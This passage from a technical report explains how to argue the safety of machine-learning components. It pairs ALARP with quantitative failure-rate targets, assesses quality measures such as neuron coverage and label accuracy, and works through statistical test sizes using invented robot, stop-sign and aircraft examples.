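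Many assurance cases start from the claim that a component is "sufficiently" safe and divide it into smaller claims that also use the word "sufficiently". AMLAS, a widely used method from the University of York, works this way. According to Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, this caused difficulty because, after many steps, a reviewer has to judge whether the training data are sufficiently good and whether the trained model is sufficiently correct. How good the data must be depends on how well the model copes with faulty data, so the reviewer cannot settle either claim without the other.

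If the fixed safety target and ALARP are argued separately, a test of the finished component shows whether its failure rate is low enough, whatever the quality of the training data. Nobody has to say how much neuron coverage (the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate) would make the component safe.

### The effort curve

The researchers plot the relation between the two criteria as a curve, with effort or cost on the horizontal axis and the probability of a safety-related failure, which they call uncertainty, on the vertical axis. The curve falls steeply at first, then flattens as each further improvement takes more effort or money. A horizontal line marks the highest acceptable failure probability.

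The curve first crosses this line where the team's estimate of the failure probability reaches the target. Further along, the curve flattens so much that the next improvement would cost more than ALARP requires the company to spend. In the researchers' diagram, the team must go further still to show with the required confidence that the component meets the target.

The invented figures below show the same pattern for the gesture component. The target is one false detection in 5,000 encounters without a signal, or 20 in 100,000. Each package of work costs £50,000.

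| Work completed | Total cost | False detections per 100,000 | Cost of reducing this rate by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 | – |
| Package 1 | £50,000 | 40 | £1,250 |
| Package 2 | £100,000 | 20 | £2,500 |
| Package 3 | £150,000 | 12 | £6,250 |
| Package 4 | £200,000 | 8 | £12,500 |
| Package 5 | £250,000 | 6 | £25,000 |

The estimate reaches the target after package 2. Suppose that reducing the rate by one false detection in 100,000 prevents harm worth £3,000 over the life of the fleet. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must pay up to £9,000 for that reduction, so ALARP requires package 3 but not package 4.

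After package 3, the component is well within its target, but the team may be unable to show this. To pass a test of 100,000 encounters at 99% confidence, the component can make at most nine false detections. Its chance of passing is about 24% after package 3 and 72% after package 4. The target therefore gives the company a reason to do work that ALARP does not require.

The horizontal axis combines two kinds of spending. Work on the model reduces the failure rate, whereas extra test data only makes a low rate easier to demonstrate. The package 3 version would have about a 95% chance of passing if the team tested it on 400,000 encounters. If the additional encounters cost less than £50,000 to collect, the team could satisfy both claims this way, although package 4 would have made the robot safer.

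The proposal is less strict than British law about when a team may stop work under ALARP. It lets the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit vary with the business case, whereas HSE disregards a project's financial viability. It also refers only to reasonable investment, with no disproportion factor. On an ordinary cost-benefit test, the company could stop after package 2, because package 3 costs £6,250 for each £3,000 of benefit. The proposal also confines ALARP to a middle region of risk, although the British duty applies at every level. A team in Britain can use the two-claim structure but should take the rules for its ALARP claim from HSE and ONR.

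### When one criterion requires more than the other

In the table, the target determines how much the company must spend. The company can pay for package 4, run the larger test, or change something other than the model. It could add a second scanner, reduce the robot's speed, or keep the robot to well-lit aisles. It could also drop the gesture component and have the robot wait until the person walks away.

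The 2021 proposal leaves open whether a company should pursue a product that needs more investment than is reasonably practicable, and treats this question as not directly related to safety. It may still be the company's main decision. If the company can't show that the component meets the target at a commercially viable cost, it should not deploy the component.

Keeping the robot out of the factory may also lead to deaths if forklift operators make more mistakes than it would. Adler and Klaes warn that gaps in European machinery standards could keep out autonomous systems that would increase safety. But a company can use this argument only if it has evidence that its robot is safer, which it lacks here. Wolny and colleagues describe a way to collect such evidence. A company starts with a few demonstrators under a human safety supervisor, as robotaxi companies have done, and reduces the supervision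 as field data strengthen the safety argument.

If the target is lenient, ALARP determines the spending. With a target of one false detection in 1,000, the component would almost certainly pass its test after package 1. The company would still have to carry out packages 2 and 3, because both cost less than £9,000 per unit reduction in the rate. It would then have to test the component again, because the earlier result applies to a version it no longer plans to use.

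### Which phases support which claim

The researchers divide the component's lifecycle into five phases and assign each phase to one or both claims.

| Phase | Supports ALARP? | Supports the target? | Example for the gesture-reading robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes | The operating scope, the definition of a signal and the value of N |
| Construction | Yes | No | The choice of model and the search for better training settings |
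| Analysis | Yes | No | Error rates on analysis data and a study of the gestures behind the errors |
| Testing | No | Yes | False detections on unseen test data |
| Operation | Yes | Yes | Warnings in poor light and checks that the factory still matches the scope |

A mistake in the specification can undermine both claims. If the specification leaves out workers wearing gloves, developers will not collect pictures of gloved hands, and testers will measure a failure rate that does not apply to the real factory.

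Building a model is largely trial and error, and the researchers think it would rarely be reasonable to prescribe a type of model or a minimum number of passes through the training data. They propose that the team monitor what each measure achieves and stop when further effort brings little improvement. For example, a random search for better training settings would continue as long as the model kept improving by a reasonable amount.

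Kläs and colleagues explain that developers need construction and analysis to reach the target, but that neither phase provides evidence of how often the remaining faults will cause failures in use. In *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues make the same ALARP claim for each relevant phase, that the phase's safety measures reduce the probability of a safety violation in operation as much as reasonably practicable.

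Training, analysis and test data need different qualities, so each has its own lifecycle instead of being handled in a separate data phase. Test data must represent the operating scope, while a team may deliberately include more rare gestures in the training data than the robot will ever encounter.

The researchers organize the argument by lifecycle phase so that reviewers can check it for gaps. An assurance case built around the known weaknesses of neural networks is probably incomplete, because nobody has a full list of those weaknesses. A list of phases is easier to complete, but it does not show that the team considered every worthwhile measure within each phase. To judge the model construction phase, a reviewer still has to know which models a competent developer would have tried.

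### What happens after a failed test

The researchers say testing does not support the ALARP claim because testers are not trying to improve the component. But when a component fails a test, the team goes back to constructing it. Suppose the gesture component makes 14 false detections in a test, five over the limit, and eight involve workers carrying boxes. The team trains the model on more pictures of such workers, repeats the test and counts six false detections.

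The component has probably become safer, and the team can cite the retraining in its ALARP argument. But the six false detections are weak evidence that the component meets the target, because the team has now used the old test data as analysis data.

A new test set does not remove the problem entirely. At 99% confidence, a component that fails exactly as often as the target allows can have a 1% chance of passing. If a team tests ten such versions, each on a new dataset, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%. The assurance case should therefore list every test the team has run, including those the component failed.

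Test results are also useful in the ALARP calculation, which starts from the present risk. Unseen test data give a fairer estimate of that risk than the analysis data the team used to select its model. The ALARP argument can therefore use test results, even though the table's strict separation is sound as a rule about independent evidence.

An ALARP argument also cannot replace evidence that the target is met. Kläs and colleagues reject the idea that a team can ignore the remaining errors in its test data once it has corrected the data as far as reasonably practicable, because in most real projects making those errors negligible would cost far more than is reasonably practicable. The team has to estimate the label fault rate and count it against the target.

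### Later changes and criticism

Kläs and colleagues also extended the target claim beyond test results to include protection during operation. In their example, a stop-sign recogniser may cause a safety violation in at most 0.2% of cases. They estimate that the car is outside the operating scope, public streets in Germany, in 0.05% of cases and assume that the recogniser fails in all of them. This leaves about 0.15% for failures within the scope. If a monitor in the car catches at least 30% of these failures, the recogniser itself can have a failure rate of about 0.21% (0.15 ÷ 0.7). But the estimate for driving outside the scope depends partly on expert judgement, and two test results that each have 99.99% confidence may together provide only 99.98%.

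Adler and Klaes added two steps before the split. Developers first argue that conventional software could hardly replace the learned component. They then show they have limited the consequences of its failures as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks. In the factory, workers might be able to give way without machine learning, by pressing a button on a radio transmitter. A company that never considered the button would have a weak ALARP case, however well it had trained the gesture component.

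The original proposal came from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. In the project's policy paper, *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen*, Beining (2021) recommended publicly supported trials of assurance cases in real industrial applications, faster work on standards, and a culture change to bring safety engineers and AI developers together. She suggested that a standard might require developers to demonstrate a certain failure rate with a certain confidence, which corresponds to the target claim. A similar rule for ALARP would be harder to write because ALARP provides no fixed figure. In an article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, Adler and Kläs advised regulators to focus on the claims at the top of an assurance case, since detailed requirements may be irrelevant to a particular product.

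Experts at an ExamAI workshop objected that two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same assurance case, and that few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to review one. They also warned that suppliers may be unwilling to disclose the details that a manufacturer needs. According to the 2021 proposal itself, critics could attack the ALARP claim because engineers know too little about which measures work, and the target claim because there is too little practical experience. It proposes collecting data during operation to address both criticisms.

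Pairing a limit with ALARP predates this proposal. British defence policy requires it, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats it as a typical part of showing that a system is acceptably safe. The Fraunhofer researchers' contribution was to apply the pair to a single learned component and assign the evidence by phase.

Other papers separate the two criteria less clearly. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines ALARP as setting a threshold for acceptable risk, which would leave a developer with no separate reason to reject the one-in-200 stop-sign recogniser. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* lists ALARP, MEM, GAMAB and positive risk balance as possible ways to define acceptable risk, but does not require developers to use more than one.

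*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes using ALARP to handle the apparently infinite severity of an existential catastrophe from frontier AI, but developers would still need a separate limit on the risk.

The Fraunhofer structure has not become standard practice. One aim of the LOPAAS project, in which Fraunhofer IESE worked with Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York, was to combine the structure with AMLAS. In 2025, Wolny and colleagues still found no consensus on how to structure these arguments. They also found no detailed published safety case for AI in machinery, the field the gesture-reading robot comes from. Adler co-wrote their paper, so it is not an independent review of the proposal.

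## Why most quality measures have no evidence-based target

A quality measure is a number that describes the data, the model or the testing, such as the share of labels that are correct. A team working towards ALARP produces many of these numbers, but for most of them, nobody has an evidence-based target, which is a threshold backed by data that link the measure to safety-related failures. If a team had evidence that 98% label accuracy was enough for its hand-signal recogniser, it could stop checking labels at 98% and cite that evidence in the assurance case.

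### What a justified threshold needs

An evidence-based target requires a measure that gives two teams the same number when they use the same model and data. It also requires data showing how safety-related failures in use change with the measure. That relationship must hold for the particular model and operating scope, or the target may be far too strict or far too lenient.

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) gives the example of a gap in the training data that might leave a model poor at recognising pedestrians in the dark. This weakness leads to a safety-related failure only if the model gives a wrong output for a dark image and later processing, such as a comparison with radar, does not catch the error. Label accuracy and data coverage describe only the start of this chain, and many later factors affect whether a poor score on either leads to a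 failure. Burton therefore expects developers to argue that the property they measure correlates clearly with the remaining safety-relevant failures, and that their method measures it accurately.

Collecting this evidence is expensive. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of its hand-signal recogniser on copies of the same dataset whose label accuracy ranges from 90% to 100%. If the best versions make 20 false detections in 100,000 encounters and the worst make 40, the company needs about 100,000 encounters per version to tell the best from the worst. It could reuse the encounters for every version, but would still have to train and test 20 versions to justify one threshold. Testing the finished component on those encounters would measure its failure rate directly, so a single project has little reason to pay for the larger study.

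Several companies could share the cost of an experiment, but their components would do different jobs, and the result might not apply to all of them. Comparing finished projects would be cheaper but less reliable. Teams that label carefully probably also buy better cameras and test more, so their components could fail less often for reasons unrelated to the labels.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of many small computing units, often called neurons, each of which outputs a number for every input. Testers count a unit as activated if its output exceeds a threshold, t:

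neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all units)

The tester chooses t. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017), a paper on a tool for generating test images, introduced the measure as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because a typical network runs the same instructions for every image and a single test can cover nearly all of them.

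Anyone who knows t and has the tests can compute neuron coverage exactly, but the result does not depend on whether the component answers correctly. Suppose 1,000 photographs of bare hands activate 950 of a network's 1,000 units. The team then tests 1,000 photographs of gloved hands, which activate no new units, and the component misreads 100 of them. Neuron coverage stays at 95% even though the new tests revealed a serious weakness.

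In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage is a useful measure. They modified existing methods of generating difficult test inputs so that the inputs would activate more units, then compared the resulting test sets. Test sets with higher coverage tended to detect fewer defects, contain inputs that were less natural and produce outputs with a stronger bias towards particular results. This is a good reason not to generate tests just to increase coverage. But the inputs were artificial, so the experiment does not show how neuron coverage relates to failures in service.

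Burton groups neuron coverage with other measures of a model's internal workings. He warns that these may not directly measure anything that leads to errors, though they can support other analyses. In 2021, the Fraunhofer IESE researchers who proposed the two-claim assurance case found no practical experience or empirical evidence showing what level of neuron coverage is sufficient. The road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800 does not appear to fill this gap. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British standards body BSI, lists the specification's requirements for design, data and testing, and none of those listed gives a required level of neuron coverage.

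### Coverage of input conditions

A team can also measure how many of the conditions in the operating scope appear in its data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car's stop-sign recogniser. It lists six features: rain, fog, angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The paper requires samples of every viable combination.

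The coverage figure depends heavily on what the team counts. About 20 well-chosen images can include every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with a severely damaged sign, so a team could report 100% coverage of pairs with 20 images or of full combinations with 1,728. Covering every combination for each of the 43 types of sign in Hawkins's example would take 74,304 images (43 × 1,728), but the dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations cannot occur, which lowers the number needed, but many of the images will show ordinary weather. The dataset contained too few images of heavy rain, and the developers added synthetic ones.

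Even complete coverage reveals little about the failure rate. If the recogniser misreads 10% of signs in dark, foggy conditions, it has a 90% chance of correctly reading a single test image from those conditions. Coverage also gives rare and common combinations the same weight, but the failure rate in use depends on how often each occurs. And the experts who list the features may leave something out. If none of them thinks of stickers on signs, the test set can cover every listed combination without including a sign that has a sticker on it.

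Burton recommends covering groups of similar inputs and testing unusual cases because this makes a test set better at finding failures, but he does not derive a percentage for sufficient coverage. The requirements Hawkins lists call for suitable methods of choosing tests, including tests at the boundaries of each condition, but they set no percentage either.

### Label accuracy

Label accuracy is the share of data points with a correct recorded answer, or one minus the label fault rate. A team usually estimates it by having people recheck a sample, which works only if they agree on what a correct label is. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) discusses a driverless regional train whose learned component marks the track's pixels in camera images. One annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track structure. Each could work consistently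 and still find most of the other's labels wrong.

The effect of mislabelled data on failures depends on which labels are wrong. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, research has shown that neural networks can learn well despite random label errors, but systematic errors are more likely to teach them a wrong pattern. They call the exact effect an open problem. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels for the hand-signal recogniser are wrong, so label accuracy is 98%. If the errors are scattered at random, the component may still learn the signal correctly. With the same accuracy, if all 200 errors are on pictures of workers carrying boxes, labelled as giving way, the component may learn to drive at anyone carrying a box.

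Schnitzer and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how label errors affect a particular component. The team trains one copy of a model on accurate labels and another on labels with deliberate errors, then tests both on separate, accurately labelled data. The training setup must otherwise be identical and match that of the real component. This is one of the few practical ways to get evidence for a label-quality threshold for that component, because the team can vary the number and kind of errors.

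The experiment still measures average performance, not safety-related failures. For the track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues use intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true track divided by the total area the two cover. A limit of 0.01 on the loss of performance would accept a fall in the average score from 0.95 to 0.94. That fall could come from slightly less accurate track edges in every image, which may not matter, or from the component missing the track completely in about 1% of images and performing as before in the rest.

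Schnitzer and colleagues also require a human to review more than x% of the labels, but let each project choose x. Label faults in test data also distort the measured failure rate.

### Robustness to small input changes

Robustness measures how much an input can change before the component gives a wrong answer. A team can test many changes to look for the smallest harmful one, or try to prove mathematically that no change up to a given size causes an error. Paterson and colleagues say these proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. They add that a mathematically convenient measure can lose practical meaning. For example, a tiny adjustment to every pixel may not resemble anything a camera will record.

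Robustness also differs from accuracy. A component that answered "no stop sign" to every image would get a perfect robustness score if the measure counted only changed answers. The measure therefore has to count changes from correct answers, and the team must measure accuracy separately.

Realistic changes are more useful. Hawkins adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to images and finds that his example component meets its performance requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. To use this result in a safety argument, the developers need to know what density of real fog corresponds to 0.5 and how often the car will encounter denser fog. Paterson and colleagues accept the result as evidence of robustness if 0.5 is more haze than the car should encounter in normal operation.

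Which kinds of robustness matter depends on the application. In the train project, the risk analysis found it very unlikely that an attacker would craft images to fool the track detector, so the developers did not require robustness to such attacks. They did require robustness to rain, dust on the lens and sensor noise. For each of these conditions, the team has to choose a minimum performance, taking into account how likely the condition is and how severe its effects would be.

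### Deriving a limit from an aircraft safety objective

Some thresholds can come from the safety target of the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a component that detects No Entry signs as an aircraft taxis and helps to warn the crew. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure, such as the loss of this warning, at most once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis had divided that allowance among the system's parts and given missed signs a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The analysts assumed a four-hour flight with an average of two signs, and so halved that probability to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.02%.

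The component receives 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if it fails on seven or more. If p is the probability of failing on each image, and the failures are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. P reaches the objective when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin. The component is therefore allowed to fail on one image in ten, even though it is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000. This limit is calculated from the safety objective, unlike a threshold for neuron coverage.

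The calculation depends on how the rest of the system works, as the table shows.

| Images of each sign | Detections needed | Failure rate per image | How failures occur | Chance of missing a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 10% | Independently | 0.005% |
| 12 | 5 | 19% | Independently | 0.04% |
| 6 | 3 | 10% | Independently | 0.13% |
| 12 | 6 | 10% | On every image of the same signs | 10% |

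The values in the second row come from an earlier study of the same system. That study used a different statistical distribution, a choice Pai considers weakly justified. In Pai's model, those values would produce twice the permitted number of missed signs.

The last row shows a more serious difficulty. Consecutive images of one sign are similar, so a component that fails on a dirty sign in one image will probably fail in the next. If it failed on every image of 10% of signs and on no others, it would meet the 10% limit per image but miss signs 500 times as often as the objective allows. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but says that he uses the formula only to set requirements and that developers must verify the component on realistic, correlated data. One of those requirements is the overall limit of 0.02%, and testing against it would expose the problem, though testing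 against the 10% limit alone might not.

Several other numbers are choices. Pai could have required five or seven detections, and his acceptable failure rate per image varies from about 0.09 to 0.18 across these options. His test set of 26,393 images follows from setting the tolerance at half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. A quarter of the gap would have required four times as many images. He also leaves out false alarms, which he acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic.

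### Why thresholds do not transfer

The third row of the table uses the same model as the first, but is for an aircraft that taxis twice as fast and a camera that captures only six images of each sign. A 10% failure rate per image would then no longer be acceptable, because the component would miss signs more than six times as often as the objective allows.

Paterson and colleagues require their stop-sign recogniser to detect a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres, so it may miss the sign in 5% of them. An engineer who borrowed Pai's 10% for the car would allow twice as many misses. The acceptable rate of false detections also depends on the system around the component. Paterson and colleagues limit these to less than 1% of frames, but at 20 frames a second, a rate of 1% would mean a false stop sign every five seconds on average. That might be harmless if the car waits for several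 detections in a row before braking, but dangerous if it brakes at the first.

Engineers can recalculate these limits for a new system, but they have no equivalent formula for neuron coverage or label accuracy. A network with twice as many units will have different coverage on the same tests, and nobody knows whether the old threshold is too high or too low for it. Burton doubts that one set of methods and metrics will suit every technique and application, though he thinks proven sets may emerge for particular ones.

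### Methods that leave the number to a justification

Burton's own framework combines several measures into one argument:

E₁ ≥ VT₁, E₂ ≥ VT₂, …, Eₙ ≥ VTₙ, therefore 1 − λ ≥ AC

Each E is a measurement result, and each VT is the validation target it has to reach. λ is the failure rate of the whole learned system, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that it behaves safely. The "therefore" is an inference from evidence, not a mathematical proof, and Burton calls it a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible. He adds a target for the share of each kind of error that checks during operation must catch. If these checks can filter out most false alarms but cannot detect missed pedestrians, the model needs a stricter limit on missed pedestrians. This shows developers which numbers they need and how they interact, but Burton leaves the values as symbols. In his pedestrian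 example, he also leaves the required detection rate to the application.

AMLAS, the University of York method that Paterson and colleagues describe, has six stages that run from defining the component's safety role to deploying it. At each stage, developers fill in a standard pattern of claims and evidence. When they translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, they must explain why meeting the model requirements will satisfy the system requirements. They can ask experts to review the translation, or they can simulate a system that meets the model requirements and check whether it behaves safely.

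In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues combine three requirements, on missed signs, false detections and the position of the sign, into a single minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision. This score rises when a detector finds more objects, places them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. A detector that finds the stop sign in 92% of frames, always in the right place and with no false alarms, would score about 0.92 and pass. It would still miss the sign in 8% of frames, when the safety requirement allows only 5%.

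Paterson and colleagues do ask developers to show that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, and the detector above would fail that check. They also say a single value can rarely define safe performance. They describe how developers might justify 0.90 by calculating distances from the video images, but they do not give the results. The 95% comes from an analysis of how many missed signs would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Experts set the ranges of fog, rain and other conditions. An assurance case based on AMLAS lets a reviewer see these judgements, but the reviewer still has to decide whether they are right.

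Hawkins's example for BSI gives the same threshold of 0.90, but it is not independent support because he co-wrote the AMLAS paper and both use the same stop-sign recogniser. The ISO/PAS 8800 requirements he lists call for a justification that the refined safety requirements are reasonable, and for pass or fail criteria for each test. The 0.90 comes from his example, so a developer who copied it could not claim that the specification required it.

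Schnitzer and colleagues apply a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns to the train. The method starts from a list of known problems with learned components. The team divides each problem into specific goals and writes requirements that it can judge true or false. For example, synthetic images may differ from real ones, so the team compares the component's performance on both. It also compares how the network's units respond to them, in case the scores are similar for the wrong reasons. The differences in performance and in response must both stay below a limit.

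A group of safety, AI and railway experts has to set that limit, and Schnitzer and colleagues offer no general method for doing so. They warn that fixed thresholds for a component can give false confidence when its effect on the whole system is unclear. They also say that addressing every concern on the list does not produce an estimate of the probability of harm. They leave better ways of choosing thresholds to future work.

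### When the measure becomes the goal

A team under pressure to reach a threshold will look for an easy way to do it. Suppose its tests activate 950 of a network's 1,000 units and a customer demands 98% neuron coverage. The team can feed the network meaningless patterns until another 30 units activate. It can also delete the 50 units that no test has activated, which raises coverage to 100% without any new tests. Neither step is evidence that the component will fail less often.

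The same thing can happen with labels. Of the 200 wrong labels, 180 might be obvious slips on clear pictures and 20 might be on difficult pictures of workers carrying boxes. Correcting the slips would raise accuracy from 98% to 99.8% but leave the 20 errors that might teach the component to drive at people.

A threshold can therefore weaken the relationship between measure and failures that justified it. Label accuracy might predict failures quite well when teams check labels at random, but much less well once they start checking the easiest pictures first. Evidence collected before the threshold existed would then overstate how much safety the threshold provides.

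Improving one measure can also make another worse. For example, a model that misses fewer pedestrians may raise more false alarms. Burton treats safety assurance as balancing several such properties, and criticises machine-learning research for optimising them one at a time. A team can guard against this by tracking safety-related errors on its analysis data alongside each quality measure. If label accuracy keeps rising but false detections do not fall, the team is probably correcting the wrong labels.

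### Conventional software and the case for fixed thresholds

Standards for conventional software often prescribe quality measures. Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines require a more rigorous process where a failure would be more severe and, by design, avoid failure probabilities. DO-178C, the main guideline for airborne software, calls for tests that run every statement in moderately critical software. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

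Code coverage rules have a rationale that neuron coverage lacks. A developer can usually trace a line of code to a requirement, and a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. A unit in a neural network rarely has such a clear purpose. Even so, full code coverage does not establish a failure rate. For example, a test with two working sensors can run a line that divides by the number of working sensors, but the program will still crash when both sensors fail. The Fraunhofer IESE researchers argue that conventional safety measures also need empirical evidence of their effectiveness. Developers accept code coverage largely because the industry has long used it and agreed on its use.

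Such agreement is useful because an auditor can quickly check whether a test set includes 95% of the listed conditions, whereas deciding whether its coverage is "sufficient" takes knowledge of both the application and machine learning. A team that is behind schedule can usually find an argument that its data are good enough, but it will find it hard to argue that 91% meets a 95% target. For matters of judgement, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring a set number of independent experts to approve the choice of model, so that an auditor can at least confirm that the review took place.

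Fixed thresholds are easiest to defend as minimums. If a test set contains no images of fog, it provides no direct evidence about performance in fog, and no statistical study is needed to justify rejecting it for a car that will drive in fog. A regulator could reasonably require some tests of every important condition, a second annotator for difficult images and a written definition of each label. These rules would catch careless work, but meeting them would not show that a component was safe.

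Teams risk stopping at the minimum when ALARP may still require them to add the missing conditions. Without evidence for an upper threshold, they can monitor the cost and benefit of further work and use these to decide when to stop.

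## How many tests show that a failure-rate target is met

A team can show that the finished component meets its safety target by testing it on unseen cases, even though most quality measures have no evidence-based target. The target and the confidence level determine how many cases the team needs and how many failures it can accept.

### Tests without a failure

If a component fails each test case independently with probability p, its chance of passing all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team chooses n so that a component with a failure rate exactly at the target would have at most a small chance, α, of passing them all. The confidence level is 1 − α.

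(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For a target failure rate of 0.001 and 99% confidence (α = 0.01), the team needs 4,603 test cases without a failure. A component that fails at exactly the target rate has about a 1% chance of passing them all, and a component with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. The number of cases needed is close to ln(1/α)/p, where p is the target rate, or about 4.6/p at 99% confidence.

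| Target | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of tests needed, but making the failure-rate target ten times stricter multiplies it by ten.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many components that meet the target. A component that fails half as often as the target allows has only a 10% chance of getting through 4,603 cases without a failure. Even a component with a tenth of the target failure rate will fail the test more than a third of the time.

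### Tests that allow some failures

A larger test can allow some failures. The team accepts up to r failures in n cases if a component exactly at the target would have at most a chance of α of doing that well:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, summed from i = 0 to r

In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, the target failure rate is 0.002, the confidence level is 99.99% and the test set has 100,000 images of stop signs. A recogniser exactly at the target would miss about 200 signs, with a standard deviation of 14. To pass, a recogniser must miss fewer than 149. Images without stop signs are unnecessary because only a missed sign counts as a safety-related failure in this example.

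The team could reach the same confidence with 4,601 images and no misses. But a recogniser that misses one sign in 1,000, half the target rate, would pass that test only 1% of the time. It would miss about 100 signs in the larger test and almost certainly pass.

The limit of 149 applies if the car never leaves its operating scope, public streets in Germany, and has no monitor for doubtful outputs. When Kläs and colleagues account for both, the failure rate that the test must rule out becomes

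(target − u × (1 − g)) / (1 − u − d)

Here u is the share of cases outside the operating scope, g is the share of those cases that the car detects, and d is the share of failures within the scope that a monitor catches. Undetected cases outside the scope count as failures, because nobody can test the recogniser on a representative sample of out-of-scope cases. The last column below gives the result of the binomial calculation for each new limit.

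| Conditions | Failure rate to rule out | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Always in scope, no monitor | 0.20% | Fewer than 149 |
| Outside the scope in 0.05% of cases | 0.15% | About 105 |
| The same, with a monitor that catches 30% of failures | 0.21% | About 160 |
| The same, and the car detects 49.5% of out-of-scope cases | 0.25% | About 190 |

If the car were outside the scope in 0.2% of cases and never detected this, those cases would use up the entire failure rate the target allows, so no test result could show that the target was met.

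In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but with so few failures the team can claim with 99.99% confidence only that it catches at least 30%. A better recogniser would produce fewer failures on which to test the monitor. If the recogniser failed 100 times and the monitor caught 43 of those failures, the team could claim only about 25%.

The 49.5% comes from assuming that half the out-of-scope cases occur abroad, where satellite positioning detects 99% of them. Other detectors compare new images with the test images. Kläs and colleagues recommend these detectors but doubt that the calculation should include their effect, because there is no representative set of out-of-scope images to measure it with. Wrong labels in the test data reduce the number of misses allowed.

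### After a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out how much more testing a system needs after it fails. Their case was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation in which the software must shut the reactor down. This target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple system without software. The plan was to run 5,000 realistic demands on the operator's simulator without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 required.

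If the software failed on one demand, the operator could in principle leave the fault in place and keep testing, because one failure in 6,636 demands would still meet the target at 99% confidence. But a regulator is unlikely to license a reactor with a known fault in its protection software, so the operator has to remove the fault and test again. The obvious rule is to repeat the original test. This seems cautious because it doesn't count the demands the software handled before it failed.

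Littlewood and Wright showed that this rule is not always cautious, because it also ignores the failure. A failure on the tenth demand suggests that the software is poor and may contain more faults. Also, a team that kept repeating the test would eventually pass, however bad its software was.

Their own rule uses Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it with the test results:

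1. Before the test, treat every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. After r failures in n demands, weight each possible rate p by pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, which is proportional to the chance of that result.
3. Stop when at least 99% of the total weight lies below 0.001.

Without failures, this takes 4,602 demands, one fewer than the standard calculation. It takes 6,635 in total with one failure and 8,402 with two. These totals include the demands made before each failure, and no demand since the last repair may have failed.

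If the software fails on the first demand, it therefore needs 6,634 more demands. If it fails on the 1,000th, it needs 5,635 more, and if it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs 2,033. Repeating the original test is too lenient when the failure comes before the 2,033rd demand and stricter than this rule when it comes later.

In an example from Littlewood and Wright, the first failure comes on the 1,200th demand. The software then needs 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435 more demands (the paper prints 5,335, an arithmetic error). If it fails again after another 2,500 demands, it has handled 3,700 in total and needs 8,402 − 3,700 = 4,702 more.

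### A stricter rule based on prediction

For safety-critical systems, Littlewood and Wright proposed setting a required probability that the next m demands will all succeed, rather than a required confidence that the failure rate is below some limit. Being 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher. It also does not directly give the probability that the system will work through a given period, which is what the operator wants to know.

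With the same starting assumption, the probability after n demands without a failure is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The standard test for a failure-rate target of 0.001 requires 4,602 successful demands. Software that passes has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without a failure, an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000, and an even chance of handling the next 4,603. If a warehouse vehicle encounters 1,000 workers a day, passing the test therefore gives it only an 82% chance of a first day without a failure.

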